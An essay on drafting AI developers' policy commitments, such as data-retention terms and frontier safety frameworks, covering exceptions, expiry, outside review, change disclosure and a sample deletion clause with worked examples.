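Anthropic benefited from a similar separation in 2026. It had justified its rule of keeping logs for 30 days as a way to find attacks, so it could later let customers hold the logs without giving up that purpose. Its first scaling policy had instead fixed a method by requiring a round of tests every three months. Anthropic later found that this schedule led its teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly.

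A commitment needs both a purpose and a minimum that people can check, such as deleting customers' requests within 30 days. With only a purpose, a developer could claim to "protect customers' privacy" whether it kept their requests for a day or a decade. A minimum that is too low adds nothing to what the developer would do anyway, and the developer will eventually abandon one that is too high, as Anthropic abandoned security against state-backed hackers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes how Anthropic's staff tested goals for its safety roadmap by asking when they might wish they had not committed to each one. If a drafter can easily think of such circumstances for a requirement, it probably belongs among the means.

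### Apply new terms only to new products or future data

A new condition damages trust least when everyone it affects can still refuse it. Anthropic's retention rule allowed refusal because it covered only newly released models, but Gateway Learning's retroactive privacy policy did not.

Customers also need enough notice to act. Businesses told Anthropic that when another company starts holding their data, they have to inform all their own customers and update contracts. Suppose the hospital has promised its partner clinics 30 days' notice of such a change, but the developer gives the hospital only 14. The hospital must either stop using the model for 16 days or break its promise. A developer should therefore find out how much notice its customers must give others before it sets its own notice period.

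This protection weakens with time, because a customer on the old terms is using an old model and loses both when the developer retires it. The developer could promise to keep the model and its terms available for, say, 12 months. A rule for future data also doesn't let the developer keep old requests, unless it reserved that power in its original promise.

### Name the exceptions by their effects

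An exception can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet if it names the harm instead of the technique, as OpenAI's Safety Retention clause does.

Looser wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Most developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Most also scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, which makes them less likely to notice a new threat in time to use an exception.

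*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that 16 companies with very different businesses signed essentially the same commitments, so some commitments made little sense for some of the companies.

Even a clearly stated exception can grow if the developer controls what falls under it. Anthropic's retention terms allow data flagged by its automated systems to stay in storage after day 30. If Anthropic made those systems more sensitive, so that they flagged 1 request in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000, it would keep 50 times as much flagged data without changing its terms. Customers could see this happening if Anthropic published a quarterly figure for the share of requests it flags.

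### Make exceptions costly

As in the earlier numerical example, the penalty for using an exception must outweigh the everyday temptation to use it. Disclosure is the easiest penalty to arrange, but it only works if someone reacts, and Karnofsky doubts that governments would.

A refund does not depend on public attention. Suppose the hospital has paid $120,000 for a year of service, and after four months the developer starts keeping the hospital's requests. If the hospital may leave and get its money back for the remaining eight months, the developer risks losing $80,000. If many customers could do the same, the developer would be unlikely to use the exception just for convenience.

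But a right to leave is worth little to customers without a good alternative. Rivals may have adopted the same measure against the same attack, or the hospital may need to spend more than $80,000 to move its software to another model. A developer could instead compensate customers who stay, which would also help them cover the costs of the new measure. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), for example, customers pay for their own storage and, as Help Net Security pointed out, have to staff the queue of alerts.

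### Let emergency measures expire

If an emergency measure has an end date, anyone who wants to continue it has to justify doing so. The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI had no end date and lasted 136 days, until the parties negotiated an end to it. If it had been limited to 14 days at a time, the news organizations would have had to ask the judge to renew it nine times to keep it in force that long.

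*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early warning system for frontier AI, includes expiry dates to stop governments from abusing their power to demand reports. It combines them with oversight boards and limits on how much data officials can collect and what they can use it for.

Renewal can become a formality, especially if the team that asked for the measure also decides whether to extend it. To reduce this risk, a drafter can require new evidence each time, give the decision to someone else and limit the number of renewals. Attackers can read the expiry date and wait for it to pass, so the developer needs a way to restart the measure if the attack resumes.

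### Ask an outsider to confirm the threat

Customers usually can't examine the evidence of an attack, but they may trust someone independent who has. Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports suggest what that independence would require. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Karnofsky writes that such reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and may become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the work.

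Anthropic asks these reviewers to comment within 30 days, which is reasonable for a long report but far too slow for an attack. A developer could instead act at once and agree to stop acting unless an outside reviewer confirms the threat within three days. Outsiders can work this fast, as the Utah court did in the DigiCert case. But in three days a reviewer could probably confirm only that an attack was happening, and would have to trust the developer's judgment of how much data it needed to stop the attack.

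Existing laws offer little help. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes the rules in California, New York and the European Union for leaving companies to verify their own frameworks. California's planned system of independent verifiers may change this, but for now a developer that wants a reviewer on call has to find and pay one, which gives the reviewer a reason to please the developer.

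### Set review dates

A scheduled review lets a developer correct a policy before a crisis gives people more reason to suspect its motives. Google's Project Zero, for example, revised its 2020 vulnerability disclosure rule at the end of a 12-month trial. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updating among the features these policies share.

New threats can appear between reviews, so a developer also needs a way to change its commitments before the next one. It could allow itself to tighten a commitment immediately but loosen one only after publishing a draft and accepting comments for 60 days. Anthropic's scaling policy currently requires the company to publish a new version no later than the day that version takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

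The drafter has to define "loosen" carefully, because one change can protect some people and expose others. Keeping requests longer may help the victims of a cyberattack, but it puts the hospital's patients at greater risk. The developer promised the hospital that it would delete requests, so it should treat any longer retention as a loosening, even if the reason is security.

### List every change

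The best evidence on how developers report their revisions comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected 43 versions of safety frameworks from 12 developers. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions, one commitment at a time, and recorded changes such as those to a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it binds. For eight of these pairs, the developer had published its own account of the revision, and Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn about each change.

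Developers failed to mention 118 of the 392 changes in these eight pairs and mentioned another 134 too vaguely to show what had happened. The share that readers could not properly identify was therefore

(118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64 percent.

If vague mentions count as disclosure, the figure is 30 percent.

Across all 12 pairs, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers were also less open about these changes. On the stricter measure, readers could not identify 70 percent of them, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for faster AI research and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

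Anthropic often publishes a copy of its scaling policy with every edit marked, but it did not do so for version 3.0, the policy's largest revision. In its account of that revision, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. This appears to be the list that had included cyber operations.

Stelling and colleagues recommended that developers publish change logs with reasons. Zhu's results suggest that reasons are not enough, because a developer can explain the general aim of a revision without identifying what it changed. Zhu therefore wants the law to require developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Developers that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes unexplained (a rank correlation of −0.58), and the correlation with the length of their accounts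 was weaker (−0.24). Eight pairs are too few to settle this.

A redline shows every change, but readers still have to pick out the important ones. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear. A developer should publish both a redline and a list of the material changes. It should also keep old versions available, because documents are sometimes replaced without a new version label or address. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of which contained material changes.

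The percentages depend on difficult judgments about what counts as a clear mention. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and nobody besides Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other models coded a sample, they agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether the developer had announced them clearly, so the true share of poorly disclosed changes may differ somewhat from 64 percent. Zhu draws no conclusion about whether developers concealed anything on purpose.

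### Enforce the promise through technical design

A developer can also build a system that leaves it no way to break its commitment, as OpenAI did by never storing requests from zero data retention (ZDR) customers. Axios reports that OpenAI's newer Private Safety Processing lets data stay on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further by proposing devices, attached to AI hardware, that would enforce a set of rules for a fixed period. Even the owner could not cancel the rules in that period, and others could verify that they were in force. Owners could also promise to renew the rules well before they expired. For example, a developer might lock a deletion rule for 90 days and promise to renew it by day 60. If day 60 passed without a renewal, the hospital would have 30 days to stop sending patient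 notes.

The hardware would enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one. If an attack appeared on day 5, the developer might have to wait 85 days before it could keep the requests it needed to investigate. The developer could reduce this danger by choosing a shorter period or building in a narrow exception, but an attacker or a dishonest employee could try to trigger the exception. Many promises also depend on things that hardware can't measure, such as whether an employee had a good reason to read a conversation.

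### State any dependence on rivals beside the promise

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's scaling policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival had weaker ones. Williams and Freund point out that this exception was in a footnote, even though it made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic could have put the pledge and its exception in one sentence, such as "We will pause if our safeguards are late, unless a competitor has passed the same threshold without them." People deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support its approach would then have been less likely to think the pledge was unconditional.

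A clearly stated condition can still be a bad one. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) objects that Anthropic's exception relaxed its commitments without improving anyone's protection. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if developers measure their risks against one another's. Suppose one company weakens its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, and the rival then cites the first company's new level to justify weakening its own. Both have followed their policies, and those policies allow them to do the same again. A fixed minimum for safeguards would stop the decline, and requiring strong evidence about the rival would at least slow it.

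### A sample deletion clause

The following clause of about 80 words combines several of these methods:

> We delete each request and answer as soon as we have processed it. If we discover an attack that we can detect only by comparing many requests, we may keep new requests and answers for up to 14 days, solely to stop that attack. We will tell you first and describe the threat. You may leave with a refund. Retention ends after 14 days unless an independent reviewer confirms that the threat continues. We will not train models on this data.

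Suppose that on June 1 the developer discovers a new kind of attack carried out across accounts. The clause works as intended so far, because the developer can tell its customers and begin keeping new requests the same day, and the hospital can leave if it objects.

It is less clear what happens to the data if the reviewer agrees to a renewal. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, each suspicious request added 0.1 to the log odds of misuse, which started at −11.5. If an attacker sends five requests a day, the developer has 70 after 14 days, and the probability of misuse is about 1 percent. If the developer may keep those 70 after the renewal, it has 140 after 28 days, and the probability is 92 percent. If it must delete each request after 14 days, it never has more than 70, and the probability stays at about 1 percent despite the renewal.

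A short period is more useful once the developer knows what to look for. If a detector built for this attack gives three times as much evidence per request, the developer needs only 39 requests to reach a probability above 50 percent, and the attacker will have sent them by the eighth day. The period under an emergency power can therefore be much shorter than the one needed for general monitoring.

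The clause has three other gaps. First, it does not clearly allow the developer to compare one customer's requests with another's. Second, the attacker may be a customer, and the notice would warn them, so the developer should describe the kind of harm publicly and give the technical details only to the reviewer. Third, some threats, such as the theft of API keys, never end, and a reviewer could truthfully confirm one every 14 days for years. After a set number of renewals, the developer should have to give up the measure or offer customers new permanent terms with proper notice.

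The clause bars the product team from using the retained requests to train the next model. It also bars the security team from training a detector on the attacker's requests, because the detector is also a model. Some customers will welcome this, since a detector trained on patient notes might retain traces of them after the developer deletes the originals. Others may want the protection of a better detector. The developer could allow such training only on requests that the reviewer agrees were part of the attack.

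The ban also depends on the developer not changing the clause. If its general terms let it amend any promise at any time, it could remove the clause's last sentence on June 10 and train on everything it had collected since June 1. The developer should add to the clause that later changes do not apply to data it already holds.

**A court order.** Normally the developer deletes each request at once, so it would have nothing to preserve under an order like the one against OpenAI. During an emergency, it may have two weeks of requests, and a court could order it to keep them for much longer. The clause has no exception for court orders, so the developer would have to break either its promise or the law. It would obey the court, and customers would learn that the 14-day limit was less firm than they had thought.

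The developer could fix most of these problems by adding:

> We may compare requests across customers. We may renew retention twice and keep the earlier data each time, but we will use this power for no more than 42 days in any year. If the law requires us to keep data longer, we will isolate that data, tell you unless the law forbids it, and delete the data when the duty ends. Later changes to these terms will not apply to data we already hold.

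The repaired clause is nearly twice as long, so the hospital's lawyers will need more time to understand it. It also doesn't let the developer recover requests from before June 1. That would require storing requests all the time, and the hospital would lose the main thing it wanted from the clause.

### Whether exceptions swallow the rule

Exceptions to a commitment can stay rare, although people who want tighter commitments worry that a developer will use any exception until nothing is left of the promise. Project Zero extended deadlines outside its written rules in only 10 of 2,131 cases, or less than half a percent. But even a rarely used exception can affect nearly everyone. In 2025, a single judge's order caused OpenAI's exception for legal duties to cover most of its users' chats.

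A cap limits both problems. With a limit of 42 days a year, the developer in the example could keep requests on at most 11.5 percent of days and would have a reason to save the power for serious attacks. Bagwell and Staiger found a similar benefit in trade agreements that stop a country from using the same exception again.

The developer could also use all 42 days by October and then discover a worse attack in November. People who prefer looser commitments would let the reviewer waive the cap when lives are at risk. Their opponents would reply that the developer should have used its days more carefully, and that customers will stop trusting a cap that someone can waive. A waiver seems reasonable if the reviewer has to publish the reasons and the developer has to pay customers for each extra day.

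The objection is much stronger against exceptions that a developer can use on its own, without consequence and as often as it likes. For example, OpenAI can move a customer to Private Retention just by giving notice. Such a term is useful to know about, but it leaves the developer with nearly as much discretion as if it had promised nothing.

### Whether detailed rules defeat their purpose

People who want looser commitments worry instead that staff who must satisfy a detailed rule will stop thinking about its purpose. Karnofsky thinks this is most likely when the people who carry out a requirement find it unreasonable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a related argument by the researcher Jonas Schuett that the high cost of a pause tempts developers to comply only superficially.

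Breaking a rule sometimes serves its purpose better than following it. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, it said the delay had allowed its teams to improve the tests. If so, meeting the deadline would have produced worse information about the model. But outsiders could easily verify the delay, while they had to take Anthropic's word for the improvement.

How detailed a rule should be therefore depends partly on what outsiders can see. Karnofsky would like people to judge companies by the quality of their published risk reports, not by the wording of their policies. That is sensible for reports, because anyone can read two of them and decide which is more thorough. The hospital can't judge deletion this way because it never sees what happens to its requests, so it needs a precise rule that an auditor can check.

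A precise rule can still be open to abuse. Under the sample clause, a developer could stop retention on day 14, announce a slightly different attack on day 15 and resume retention without asking the reviewer. This would comply with the clause until the developer reached the annual cap. Requiring the reviewer to confirm each new attack within three days would make this harder.

Schuett's remedy is an internal audit team, but seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic pays for an outside review of its compliance with its scaling policy about once a year, but the review covers procedures, "not substantive outcomes". An auditor who checked only procedures might approve the developer's handling of the series of slightly different attacks, since the developer had given notice and stopped on time. The hospital would learn more from an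 auditor who also examined a sample of the retained requests and reported whether the developer had needed them to stop an attack.
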